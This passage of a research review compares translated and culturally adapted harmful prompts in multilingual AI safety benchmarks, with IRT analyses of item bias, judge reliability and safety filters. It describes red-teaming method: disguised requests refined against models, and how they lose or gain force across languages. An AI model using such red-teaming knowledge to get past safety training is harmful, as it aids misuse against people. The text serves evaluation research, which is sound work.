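The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought Korean details would get past safeguards that developers had built around Western examples. Earlier studies, including the one that introduced XSafety, had also tended to find models less safe in languages other than English.

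Some of the drop came from refusals, which were about seven points more common in Korean. Models also refused more of the harmless prompts, in some cases about twice as many, so they had not simply become better at recognising harm. Among responses that were not refusals, 12 of the 14 models still gave significantly less harmful answers in Korean. The models could have been more cautious in Korean, or worse at giving detailed help.

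### Prompts that lose force in translation

Another explanation is how the prompts were made. Red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses, had disguised the harmful requests and repeatedly refined the wording against models developed mainly for American users, keeping what worked. A prompt made this way may depend on a turn of phrase or a cultural detail that is lost in Korean, even when the translator preserves the request perfectly. The model then looks safer in Korean because the translated prompt is an easier test.

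Selection alone can produce such an effect. If red-teamers try 1,000 English prompts and keep the 100 that work best, some will have worked because of a quirk of their exact wording. Those prompts would probably do worse after any rewording, even in English. Researchers could check this by refining prompts in Korean, translating them into English, and seeing whether English then looks like the safer language.

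Lee and colleagues tested the explanation differently, by having a model strip out the disguises and leave plain requests of one or two sentences. They then produced the language and setting versions as before and counted how often models complied. The average drop in compliance from English to Korean shrank to 0.9 points, partly because the models complied with only 9.6% of the plain requests, which left little room for a drop.

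The direction of the difference also varied between models, which the small average doesn't show. For the five closed models, which can't be downloaded, compliance was 4.5 points lower in Korean. For five open models from outside Korea, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4, it was 6.0 points higher. Among the Korean models, the difference ranged from 15.0 points lower for HyperCLOVA X to almost no change for K-EXAONE and Solar Open.

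With the disguised prompts, open models had shown a larger drop in Korean than closed models, 13.7 points compared with 4.0. Many open models then changed in the opposite direction, which can't be explained by a lack of room to drop further. The researchers conclude that closed models are more cautious in Korean however the request is worded, while open models had looked safer mostly because the disguises stopped working in Korean.

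This makes any benchmark that uses disguised prompts harder to adapt. Translators can preserve the request and its setting, but someone may also have to refine the prompt again in the new language, as XL-SafetyBench's developers did for each country.

### Judges that are best in English

To check the scoring for method bias, Lee and colleagues had two people apply 1,489 criteria to responses from all four versions, then compared these decisions with those of model judges. They tried every possible panel of three from 24 judge configurations and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

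The panel of judges that scored highest on the original English prompts (0.882) scored 0.754 on Korean prompts with a Korean setting, where a different panel scored 0.855. A team that had chosen its judges using only English responses would have introduced a method bias without noticing.

For the main results, the researchers used a compromise panel. Its accuracy still varied, with scores from 0.783 to 0.864 depending on the version, and its three members were also among the 14 models tested. Human ratings on 97 tasks offer some support for the results. They showed a drop in Korean for all five models checked, although the drop was statistically significant for only two.

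### Korean prompts that drew more unsafe responses

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *CAGE*, found that models responded less safely when prompts were adapted to Korea. They took requests from English benchmarks and replaced details such as the target or the method with labelled gaps. A model then wrote Korean prompts by filling the gaps with material from Korean laws, court decisions, news and online forums. For example, a request for an article insulting a racial group in New York might become a request for one insulting people from a region of Korea.

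The table gives unsafe-response rates for plain requests, all in Korean. The middle column gives the rates for prompts that GPT-4.1 adapted from its own knowledge, without the Korean sources.

| Model | Translated | Adapted without sources | Adapted with Korean sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 32.4% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.6% | 18.5% | 25.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.6% | 9.8% | 20.1% |
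| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 11.9% | 18.1% | 23.1% |

Language can't explain these differences, because every prompt is in Korean. But the adapted prompts may also have been more specific, so Kim and colleagues ran a two-by-two experiment that crossed general and detailed prompts with English and Korean. Llama gave unsafe responses to 8.6% of the detailed English prompts and 43.8% of the detailed Korean ones, and the researchers attributed the 35-point gap to culture.

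Their design doesn't support that conclusion because language and setting changed together. The detailed English prompts had American or other Western settings, and the detailed Korean ones had Korean settings. For EXAONE, which specialises in Korean, the gap was only about one point. The researchers attribute this to its knowledge of both cultures, but better safety training in Korean could have produced the same result.

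Two members of the team and a new co-author extended the comparison in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (Choi, Lim and Kim, 2026). They made 500 matched pairs of translated and adapted prompts in each of Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. In every language, four open models of modest size gave unsafe responses more often to the adapted prompts, by an average of 9.3 percentage points. The rate was higher for adapted prompts in 44 of the 48 combinations of language and type of harm.

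Choi and colleagues attribute the rise in unsafe responses solely to the added cultural context, but their own quality ratings suggest another cause. GPT-4.1 rated how fully each prompt contained the elements that its type of harm requires, on a scale of 0 to 5. In Japanese, the translated prompts averaged only 0.6 for toxic language and 1.4 for sexual content, while the adapted ones scored above 4. These two categories also had the largest increases in unsafe responses in Japanese. Some translated prompts may therefore have drawn fewer unsafe responses because they contained barely any harmful request. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Khmer the unsafe-response rate rose by 8.5 points even though the average rating rose only from 4.3 to 4.8.

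*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean benchmark that combines text with images, is based on 98 major social issues in Korea and on posts in Korean online communities. Lee and colleagues report that on this benchmark, too, models were less safe with culturally specific prompts. They attribute the disagreement with their own results to the benchmark's images and newly written requests, since their own translators had only replaced American references with Korean ones.

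They explain the conflict with Kim and colleagues in a similar way. One team had people adapt disguised prompts about national security, and the other had a model rewrite requests about many kinds of harm. The models differed too. Kim and colleagues tested small open models, and even in Lee and colleagues' study, the open models from outside Korea were less safe in Korean when the requests were plain. The studies therefore conflict less than their main results suggest, although nobody has run both sets of prompts on the same models with the same judges.

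### The same template with local details

*How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026) compares translation with adaptation in far more languages. Its dataset, MSafeTemp, consists of templates. To make each one, a model removes the harmful phrases from an English prompt, leaves gaps labelled by type, and translates the rest. The model then fills the gaps with either generic harmful terms or local ones, such as the name of an extremist group from the region. The evaluation used versions of 200 English prompts in 60 languages and of another 500 in 44 languages.

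The table gives average unsafe-response rates for some of the models on the first set.

| Model | Original English | Translated, generic details | Translated, local details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% |

In matched comparisons, local details lowered the rate for five of seven models on the first set and six of seven on the second. One possible reason is that naming a violent group makes the danger more obvious than describing it in general terms. The effect also varied between models within a single language, so no language was consistently easier or harder to adapt for.

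The model could also rephrase the text around a local detail. When the researchers compared only prompts whose surrounding wording was identical, the generic and local versions drew unsafe responses about equally often, but often not for the same requests. The researchers measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = requests that failed in both versions ÷ requests that failed in at least one version

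The index came to between 0.40 and 0.45. Suppose a model fails on ten requests with generic details and ten with local details, and six requests fail in both versions. The model has then failed on 14 different requests, so the index is 6 ÷ 14, or about 0.43. Both versions have the same failure rate, but a developer who used only one would miss four of the 14. In the actual data, about 45% of the failures that appeared in only one version appeared in the local one.

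Culture may not explain all of this, because changing the details in a template often changes the result even when the new details are generic. The researchers found that testing only one set of details per template missed roughly half the templates on which a model could fail. The low overlap is therefore evidence for an effect of local content only to the extent that it is lower than the overlap between two sets of generic details would be.

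People checked only a small part of the dataset. They made 600 judgements in 15 sets of ratings across 11 languages, with one or two raters per language. The raters found the prompts natural (4.43 out of 5) and culturally fitting (4.46). They agreed with 91% of the labels for harmful prompts but only 65% of those for harmless ones, so some of what the study counts as over-refusal may have been reasonable caution.

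The local details came from notes that Gemma 4 wrote on each culture and another model checked. The researchers used a few languages they knew to improve the instructions for writing these notes, then generated the remaining notes automatically. Like XL-SafetyBench's list, the notes may omit harms that people rarely write about. Each adapted prompt kept the harm label of its English original, although adding a local slur or armed group may make the request more serious.

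### Literal and local prompts in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026) uses better human input but measures safety less directly. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of English prompts, then rewrote them to suit local culture and language use. The researchers considered model judges too unreliable in these languages, so they looked at what happened inside the models instead of measuring unsafe-response rates.

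As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these for harmful and for harmless English prompts and took the difference, *r*(English), as the model's internal signal for refusing. They calculated the same difference in each African language, *r*(language), and asked how much of the English signal it contained:

share retained = 100 × [*r*(language) · *r*(English)] ÷ [*r*(English) · *r*(English)]

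The dots stand for multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A share of 100% means the full English signal is present, and a negative share means the difference points in the opposite direction.

The share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model in the main results. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Cultural adaptation changed the share by at most about three percentage points, sometimes up and sometimes down. The average probability that a model would begin a standard refusal was also nearly the same for literal prompts (1.05%) and adapted ones (1.15%).

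These results don't show which version draws more harmful answers. The models often repeated the prompt, switched languages or produced garbled text, so a model that didn't give a standard refusal hadn't necessarily complied. The models were also small, with seven to eight billion parameters. The study does suggest that when a model has barely learned to refuse in a language, changing the cultural details makes little difference.

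### Training safeguard models on adapted text

Adapted text can also be used to train safeguard models, or filters. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the same base model. One learned from English examples translated into eight languages. For the other, a model adapted the culturally specific English examples before translation. Across eight tests, the average F1 score (out of 100) was 81.69 with translation alone and 82.78 with adaptation.

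A gain of 1.1 points is small, and the adapted version did worse on two of the eight tests. Its two largest gains, of about four and three points, came on PolyGuardPrompts and XSafety, which Kim and colleagues class as translated benchmarks. The adapted data may therefore have helped more by adding variety than by teaching the filter about other cultures.

The procedure also removed some of the examples that a filter could have learned the most from. Joshi and colleagues kept an adapted example only if a majority of four models gave it the same safety label as the English original. This check would have excluded a joke that is harmless in America but dangerous in Thailand. The researchers add that the adapting model sometimes changed only superficial details or nothing at all.

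In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) generated new examples about Southeast Asian life instead of adapting English ones. They used about 870,000 examples per language, on 53 topics such as food, festivals and politics. Thirty-two native speakers reviewed 100 examples each and rated about 80% as high quality. The team then tested the resulting filters on SEA-SafeguardBench.

The largest SEA-Guard model scored 61.7 out of 100 on that benchmark's hardest cultural prompts in the regional languages. PolyGuard-Qwen 8B, which was trained on translated data, scored 41.0. The two filters also differ in base model, size and amount of training data, so the gap can't be attributed to adaptation alone. ShieldGemma 27B, a larger filter designed mainly for English, scored 59.4.

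In preliminary experiments, Tasawong and colleagues found that adding general safety data improved the filter's results on general tests but worsened them on cultural tests. If this result holds up, developers can't assume that more translated data will eventually cover local harms. Of the two filter studies, the one with the cleaner comparison found a small benefit from adaptation. The other found a larger benefit but had no matching filter trained on translated data for comparison.

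### How often models fail and what they fail on

Much of the apparent conflict comes from judging the value of adaptation by the average failure rate. That rate measures how often a model fails on a given set of prompts, not how many different weaknesses the prompts uncover (their coverage). An adapted benchmark can have a lower unsafe-response rate than a translated one and still reveal failures that the translated one misses.

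MSafeTemp provides the most direct evidence because it compares the two versions request by request. The Korean experiment supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues examined 1,824 cases in which the same model's safety outcome changed with the setting, and 1,048 in which it changed with the language. Across these cases, some Korean versions made a model safer and others made it less safe, even though the average harm score fell.

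Adaptation can also miss failures that translated prompts reveal. In Choi and colleagues' study, adapting the Korean misinformation prompts lowered the unsafe-response rate by 15.5 points, although adaptation raised the rate in most other categories. A developer who replaces translated prompts with adapted ones may therefore stop detecting some known weaknesses while finding new ones. Running both versions avoids this but requires more testing.

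The next table shows what each design can establish about how models respond to prompts.

| Study | Effect of language alone | Effect of setting alone | Different failures in matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in both languages | Yes, from changes in individual outcomes |
| Kim and colleagues | No | In Korean only, mixed with other changes to the prompts | No, reports average rates |
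| Choi and colleagues | No | Within each language, mixed with differences in prompt quality | Only by category of harm |
| *How I Aligned Your Model* | Yes, for translated templates | Within each language except English | Yes, from the overlap in failures |
| *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* | On internal signals only | On internal signals and the chance of refusal | No, doesn't score responses |

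Only the first of these designs can show whether a Korean setting has the same effect in English as in Korean. Developers need that information to decide whether to spend money on safety training in Korean or on teaching the model about harms in Korea. If they only want to find more failures, matched translated and adapted prompts in one language are enough.

Even a two-by-two design separates language from content only if the translated prompts keep the same meaning as the originals. If some became milder in translation, the resulting drop would be mistaken for an effect of the Korean language, so researchers also need to test individual prompts for differential item functioning (DIF).

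## Testing whether translated prompts behave alike for AI models

Test researchers check whether translation has made an item harder by comparing how pupils of equal ability do on it in each language. Researchers can run the same check on translated safety prompts by treating AI models as the pupils. One advantage over testing people is that a single model can answer every version of every prompt, whereas few pupils could take a test in both Swedish and English.

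### Models as test takers

When researchers apply item response theory (IRT) to safety, they count a safe response as a right answer, and a prompt's difficulty is how hard it is for models to respond to safely. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) had already described AI tasks as items and AI systems as respondents. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, researchers fitted IRT models to the answers of 192 language models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and could predict a language model's performance from 1% to 3% of the questions.

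A model that understands Swahili poorly will score lower on a mathematics test in Swahili, but it may score higher on a safety test, because it can't give much harmful help with a request it doesn't understand.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used IRT to find out why models respond less safely in some languages than in others. Their prompts came from MultiJail, a benchmark of 315 English prompts with translations into Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four settings for how randomly the model picks its words. They ran each of the resulting 61 configurations ten times on all 3,150 prompts, which produced 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted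 a 4 or 5 as safe. Unsafe-response rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%.

### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

An unsafe response in Bengali may come from a model that is unsafe in any language, from a general weakness in Bengali, or from something odd about one translated prompt. Zhang and colleagues gave each possibility its own term:

P = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

P is the chance of a safe response, and σ turns any number into a probability. The terms in the first pair of round brackets describe the model, and those in the second describe the prompt. The table explains the terms and gives invented values for one model answering one prompt in Bengali.

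| Term | What it measures | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in English | 1.5 |
| δ | How much this model's safety changes in Bengali | −0.2 |
| β | How hard the English prompt is to answer safely | 0.5 |
| γ | How much harder Bengali makes prompts in general | 0.3 |
| τ | How much harder this prompt is in Bengali than the other terms predict | 1.0 |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | 2 |

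For English, the researchers set δ, γ and τ to zero. The model's chance of responding safely to the English prompt is therefore σ(2 × (1.5 − 0.5)) = σ(2), or 88%. If this prompt had no gap of its own, the chance in Bengali would be σ(2 × (1.3 − 0.8)) = σ(1), or 73%. With its gap of 1.0, the chance in Bengali is σ(2 × (1.3 − 1.8)) = σ(−1), or 27%.

The unsafe-response rate for this prompt therefore rises from 12% in English to 73% in Bengali. Without the gap, it would have risen only to 27%, so a developer should look at the prompt before deciding, from the 12% and 73% figures alone, that the model needs more safety training in Bengali.

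The gap τ corresponds to differential item functioning (DIF). A positive gap means that models gave more unsafe responses to the translated prompt than expected, and a negative gap means that they gave fewer. The formula doesn't identify the cause, because a mistranslation, an unfamiliar reference and a judge's misreading can all produce the same gap. Like any DIF test, this one can't detect harms that the benchmark leaves out.

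### The 40 anchor prompts

Suppose every prompt is 0.3 harder in Bengali. The researchers could set γ to 0.3 and every gap to zero, or set γ to zero and every gap to 0.3, and both would fit the responses equally well. To choose between them, the researchers need anchor prompts whose gaps they can assume are close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues first set aside prompts that models answered safely less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, because such prompts are little help in telling models apart. For each remaining prompt, they used Lord's chi-square, a standard statistic, to measure how much its difficulty and discrimination in each language differed from those in English. They averaged the results over the nine languages and kept the 40 prompts with the lowest averages as anchors. When fitting the model, they held the anchors' differences from English close to zero and assumed that most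 of the differences for the other 275 prompts were small and a few were large.

The anchors are therefore the prompts that looked most alike across languages in the same data that the researchers wanted to test. The usual method of dropping suspect items round by round had left them with no anchors, because requiring a prompt to behave alike in all ten languages was too strict. The 40 anchors they chose are still imperfect, since a separate test that doesn't use IRT found that the average anchor differed in discrimination in three of the nine languages, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates.

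The researchers also tried their selection method on simulated data, where they knew which prompts had gaps. The table shows the results when half of the prompts had a gap.

| Direction of the gaps | Chosen anchors that had a gap |
|---|---|
| As many harder as easier | 4% |
| Sizes and directions as estimated from the real data | 27% |
| All harder | 60% |

In the last case, picking anchors at random would have worked better, since only 50% of them would have had a gap. The middle row is hard to interpret because its gap sizes come from an analysis that used the anchors in question, as the researchers acknowledge. The method is least reliable when the faults in a language all bias the results in the same direction, for example because a translator toned down most of the prompts. The toned-down prompts would then look normal, and the few faithful translations would seem to have gaps.

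### Models that were least safe in English

Based on earlier studies, researchers expected models to give the most unsafe responses in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Javanese. GPT models often fitted this pattern. But 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones.

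Grok might have looked safer in other languages only because it didn't understand the prompts. The researchers used another model to check for signs of misunderstanding, and it flagged about 2% of Grok's responses in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Removing those responses changed the unsafe-response rates by less than one percentage point.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in Korean, which they explained partly by suggesting that translation had weakened the English prompts. The same may have happened here, because MultiJail's prompts were translated from English. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely because weaker prompts should affect every company's models. They also found that 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English on XSafety. This result is stronger evidence than they suggest, since most of XSafety's prompts were originally in Chinese. Their argument about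 companies is weaker, because in Lee and colleagues' experiment the disguised prompts lost much more of their effect on open models than on closed ones.

### Mistranslations and cultural mismatches

Zhang and colleagues compared the gaps with four automatic measures of translation quality. Better translations had slightly smaller gaps, with a correlation of about −0.10, which means translation quality explained about 1% of their variance. Native speakers also rated all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts, and their ratings explained even less.

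Translation quality could still matter despite these figures, because a few bad translations can have large effects without much changing a correlation across the whole set of prompts. The native speakers rated only 40 of the 945 as poor or unintelligible, but six of those were among the 50 largest gaps, compared with about two expected by chance. The automatic measures also agreed only weakly with the native speakers, especially in Chinese, which would make any real relationship look weaker.

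The worst case was a question about stealing a car, in which the Bengali version turned "hot-wire" into "warm". The gap was 8.2, compared with 1.0 in the invented example. A question about selling drugs to children became one about selling medicine. In Chinese, a slang verb for drugging someone's drink became "secretly drink".

All three prompts had positive gaps, meaning more unsafe responses than expected, even though the errors made the requests milder. Models probably refused the English question nearly always but sometimes answered the milder one, and the judge counted some of those answers as unsafe. If so, training a model to refuse these prompts would teach it to refuse fairly innocent questions. A large gap is therefore a reason to read the prompt and some of the responses before changing the model.

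One bad prompt can also distort conclusions about whole types of harm. Zhang and colleagues report that large gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons, with smaller gaps for more abstract harms such as discrimination. Among the 100 largest gaps, the theft gaps average 4.0 and the discrimination gaps average 2.2. But the question about stealing a car accounts for at least eight of the 18 theft gaps, each in a different language. Without those eight, the theft average would be about 2.1.

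A model can respond very differently to a prompt and its translation even when the translation has the highest quality rating. Native speakers looked at 30 such prompts, all among the 50 with the largest gaps in model behavior, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some referred to something specific to the United States, such as the FBI or a Social Security number. Five of the 12 also came across differently in the target language, for example as less threatening or more formal.

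This is weak evidence that culture causes the gaps, because the researchers report no comparison with prompts that had small gaps. MultiJail contains many American references, so native speakers might have found mismatches in 12 of any 30 prompts. The speakers also found no mismatches in the other 18. A reference that seems foreign to a Bengali reader may be familiar to a model trained on a lot of text about the United States. Zhang and colleagues call cultural mismatch a plausible but unconfirmed contributing factor.

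A better test would mix prompts with large and small gaps and ask native speakers to judge them without knowing which were which. The researchers could then replace the foreign references and see whether the gaps shrank.

### Translated mathematics and knowledge tests

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, asked a similar question about capability tests, which measure what a model can do rather than whether it responds safely. They gave 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages to 102 models, and 400 multiple-choice knowledge questions in seven languages to 103 models. All the models were fairly small, with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

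The researchers estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination separately in every language, then checked whether the items ranked in the same order across languages. The table shows agreement on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings).

| Property of the item | Mathematics | Knowledge, by subject |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Discrimination | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.32 |

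Across languages, difficulty rankings agreed moderately and discrimination rankings hardly at all. Chance alone can't explain the low agreement on discrimination. When the researchers split the models into two random groups, the groups' discrimination estimates for the mathematics problems correlated at about 0.61 within a language, but the correlation between languages was only about 0.10.

Zhang and colleagues' formula gives each prompt the same discrimination (α), or how sharply it separates safe from unsafe models, in every language. If a prompt discriminates well in English but poorly in Thai, the formula has no term for the difference and may record it as a gap. Discrimination may behave differently in safety tests, but the check on the anchors suggests that it varies across languages there too.

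Difficulty rankings agreed better for science and medicine (0.65) than for other subjects (0.56), perhaps because a calculation depends less on culture than a question about society does. But when individual items were compared with their English versions, 48% of the mathematics problems tested and 32% of the knowledge questions showed DIF. Among the knowledge questions, the share was highest in science, technology and mathematics (45%) and lowest in the humanities (24%). Agreement between rankings therefore doesn't show that each item is sound, because an item can become noticeably harder and still keep its place if the items next to it are much easier or much harder. DIF also depended heavily on the target language, appearing in 21% of the knowledge questions in Spanish and 69% in Swahili.

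Some studies assume that translating a question does not change its difficulty. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) made this assumption in *The Masked Advantage*, which compared how well about 80 models answered questions in English and 13 other languages. After allowing for the models' better English, they found that models almost always had better access to local knowledge in the local language.

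However, the general questions in that study came from English and the cultural questions from local sources. If translation makes questions harder, it would lower the local-language results on the general questions and the English results on the cultural ones. The calculation would then count both losses as an advantage for the local language. The researchers kept only cultural questions whose translations native speakers had rated highly, which should reduce the problem.

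### Few independent respondents

IRT normally treats respondents as independent people, but most of the 61 configurations are near-copies. Two settings of the same model differed in estimated safety by an average of 0.04, while different models with similar unsafe-response rates differed by 0.47. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that asking the same model again may reduce noise but adds no independent respondents. It is also unclear whether a language model should count as one individual or as a population, according to *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025).

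Separate models aren't fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same errors, especially if they share a developer or a base architecture. Four Grok models supplied 16 of the 61 configurations, so one company's safety training strongly influenced which prompts seemed hard and which became anchors.

When Zhang and colleagues kept only one setting per model, six of the 16 models were least safe in English. This proportion is almost the same as before, but six models are a small basis for estimating how common the pattern is. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that standard IRT methods were designed for.

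One way to test whether the gaps carry real information is to see whether they improve predictions of new responses. Zhang and colleagues scored predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When they hid a random fifth of the results, the full formula scored 0.94 and a version without the gaps scored 0.89, so the gaps helped. But when they hid all of one company's models, the formula scored 0.83, while a simple table of how often the other companies' models had responded safely to each prompt in each language scored 0.86.

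### English as the reference

The formula measures every gap from English, so an unusual English prompt can look like a fault in its translations. The question about stealing a car had a large positive gap in at least eight of the nine other languages. Translators may have made mistakes in all eight, but models may also refuse the English question unusually often because "hot-wire" is such a clear sign of theft.

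Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other languages as the reference. English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations, so that finding doesn't depend much on the reference language. The list of the 100 largest gaps changed much more. The average Jaccard index between two such lists was 0.38, meaning they shared about 55 of their 100 entries. A developer who uses the list to decide which translations to repair should therefore check which problems appear with several reference languages.

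### Judges that vary by language

In the Korean experiment, the most accurate panel of model judges for English was not the most accurate for Korean. Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-5.2's scores by having two of the researchers score 300 responses, 30 in each language, with help from native speakers in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. One evaluator's agreement with GPT-5.2 ranged from a kappa of 0.56 in Chinese to 1.00 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili. With so few responses per language, one or two disagreements can change these figures considerably. The kappa of 1.00 in Swahili is also weak evidence that GPT-5.2 reads Swahili well, because the evaluators read those responses through Google Translate.

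They also compared three model judges on 9,450 responses. The judges disagreed about whether a response was safe in 7% of cases in Italian and 16% in Javanese. Overall, disagreement was only weakly related to the size of the gap, so the researchers concluded that judges' errors were not the main cause of the gaps. But the judges disagreed in 18% of cases for the 100 prompts with the largest gaps, compared with 10% for the rest. As with translation quality, a weak overall relationship can hide a stronger effect on the prompts developers are most likely to act on.

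Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether model judges rate the same response alike in different languages. They translated English questions and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi with Google Translate, then asked six model judges to rate every version. For questions about violence and other clear harms, each judge's safety ratings agreed across languages 85% to 97% of the time. The machine translation may have caused some of the disagreement.

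Even a small inconsistency in the judge's scoring matters when most unsafe-response rates are below 10%. A judge that is too strict with every Telugu response would make Telugu look like a harder language and raise γ. If it misreads only responses about one subject, it would change the gaps for those prompts. Native speakers could check which gaps come from the judge by scoring a sample of the original responses to the prompts with the largest gaps, without seeing the judge's scores.

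## How far survey practice carries over to AI safety work

Survey researchers designed their procedures for people, and an AI model is not a person. The argument for using those procedures in multilingual safety work anyway has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A safety benchmark is an instrument.
2. An instrument used in several cultures needs more than fluent translation.
3. Construct, method and item bias affect safety benchmarks as they affect questionnaires.
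4. Multilingual safety work therefore needs people who know how to adapt instruments, as well as translators.

All three premises hold, but with qualifications that affect which survey methods are worth borrowing.

### Whether a benchmark measures anything

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, treat prompts, scoring rules and rater instructions as measurement instruments. They want developers to define a concept before building anything to measure it. In a test of whether models help with fraud, for example, someone has to decide whether a misleading advertisement counts as fraud. A consumer lawyer could contribute to that decision, but would struggle to find it if it were recorded only in a scoring script. Wallach and colleagues add that users must check an instrument again in each new context. Translating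 a benchmark puts both its prompts and its definition of harm in a new context, so both need to be checked again.

That definition is often vague to begin with. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Two tests of the same thing should rank models similarly, but safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Two benchmarks that both used a model judge tended to agree more than two that claimed to measure the same concept. A word like "bias" covers many behaviours, so weak agreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad, but it leaves a translator unsure which part of a prompt to preserve.

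In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) object to much of what people call measurement in AI, mainly the use of human personality and intelligence tests on models. They compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The criticism mostly does not apply to multilingual safety tests, because these would borrow survey researchers' procedures rather than their questionnaires.

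Two of their other points are harder to answer. Researchers calibrate a test on a sample from a defined population, but nobody knows what a representative sample of AI models would be. Benchmarks can also be useful without measuring anything, because they rank models. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image recognition tests, the models' scores changed but the models stayed in the same order.

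A ranking may be enough for a company that wants the safest of ten models for Thai users. But anyone who claims that a model is less safe in Thai than in English is comparing scores from two versions of a test, and scores changed more than rankings did when researchers rebuilt the image tests. Supporting that claim requires a test whose scores are comparable across languages. The lack of a defined population of models to sample from is a limitation here, because a prompt that works the same way across languages for this year's models may not do so for next year's.

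*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) dismisses invariance testing of model-generated personality scores as "trivial and irrelevant", partly because even human data often fail such tests. But that argument is about models imitating people, and doesn't apply to checking whether two versions of a prompt contain the same request.

### One respondent for every language

A difference between Kenyans' and Americans' survey answers may come from the people or from the questionnaire. When one model answers two language versions of a safety test, a difference in the results may come from the model behaving differently in each language, which is what the developer wants to know, or from the prompts, the norm that defines harm, or the judge.

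Developers can also run experiments that would be impossible with people, such as giving one model hundreds of wordings of a question without tiring it. But the model's answers vary by chance. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of text and images for six Asian countries, collected three responses to each of a sample of prompts. The safety labels agreed for 80% to 97% of the prompts, depending on the country and language.

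Pretesting has a different purpose in AI safety testing. Survey researchers interview people like those who will answer the questionnaire, whereas the developer of a safety test needs people like those who might write the prompt. Some faults also matter less than in a survey, because a clumsily worded prompt can still be a clear request for help with a crime.

The evidence that AI tests need more than good translation is mixed. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) discusses an analysis of more than 2,000 multilingual benchmarks, in which localized benchmarks matched human preferences better than translated ones. That analysis didn't account for strong models tending to do well on everything, which may explain part of the difference.

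*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) offers some support for plain translation. The researchers used GPT-4o to translate the prompts and asked native speakers to rate 50 of them per language. They also translated the responses back into English and judged them again, which hardly changed the average results. These checks suggest that translation and judging did not cause the differences between languages, but they can't show whether the English prompts covered the harms that matter elsewhere.

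Fluency does help. In Zhang and colleagues' data, poorly translated prompts had an average gap of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for well-translated ones. But some prompts with perfect ratings also had large gaps, so a better translator would not have removed every problem.

### When the right answer differs between countries

Survey researchers usually see a construct that changes between cultures as an obstacle to comparison, but in safety work the change may be correct. Taking an e-cigarette on a trip is unremarkable in most countries but can break the law in Singapore. A model that warns only the traveller to Singapore has answered both travellers well, but would be marked wrong on a test that requires identical answers. Developers have to decide what a good response is in each country before they can measure how often the model gives one.

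A prompt's language doesn't determine which country's rules apply, and a translator can't solve this by choosing better words. Parrish and colleagues have Tamil prompts for both India and Singapore, so a Tamil question about e-cigarettes may have no single right answer unless it mentions a place.

Parrish and colleagues also rate safety separately from cultural appropriateness. A model that recommends giving a Chinese speaker a clock endangers no one, but it makes a cultural mistake, because the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds much like the one for attending a funeral. A benchmark with only one label would have to ignore this mistake or put it in the same category as help with a crime.

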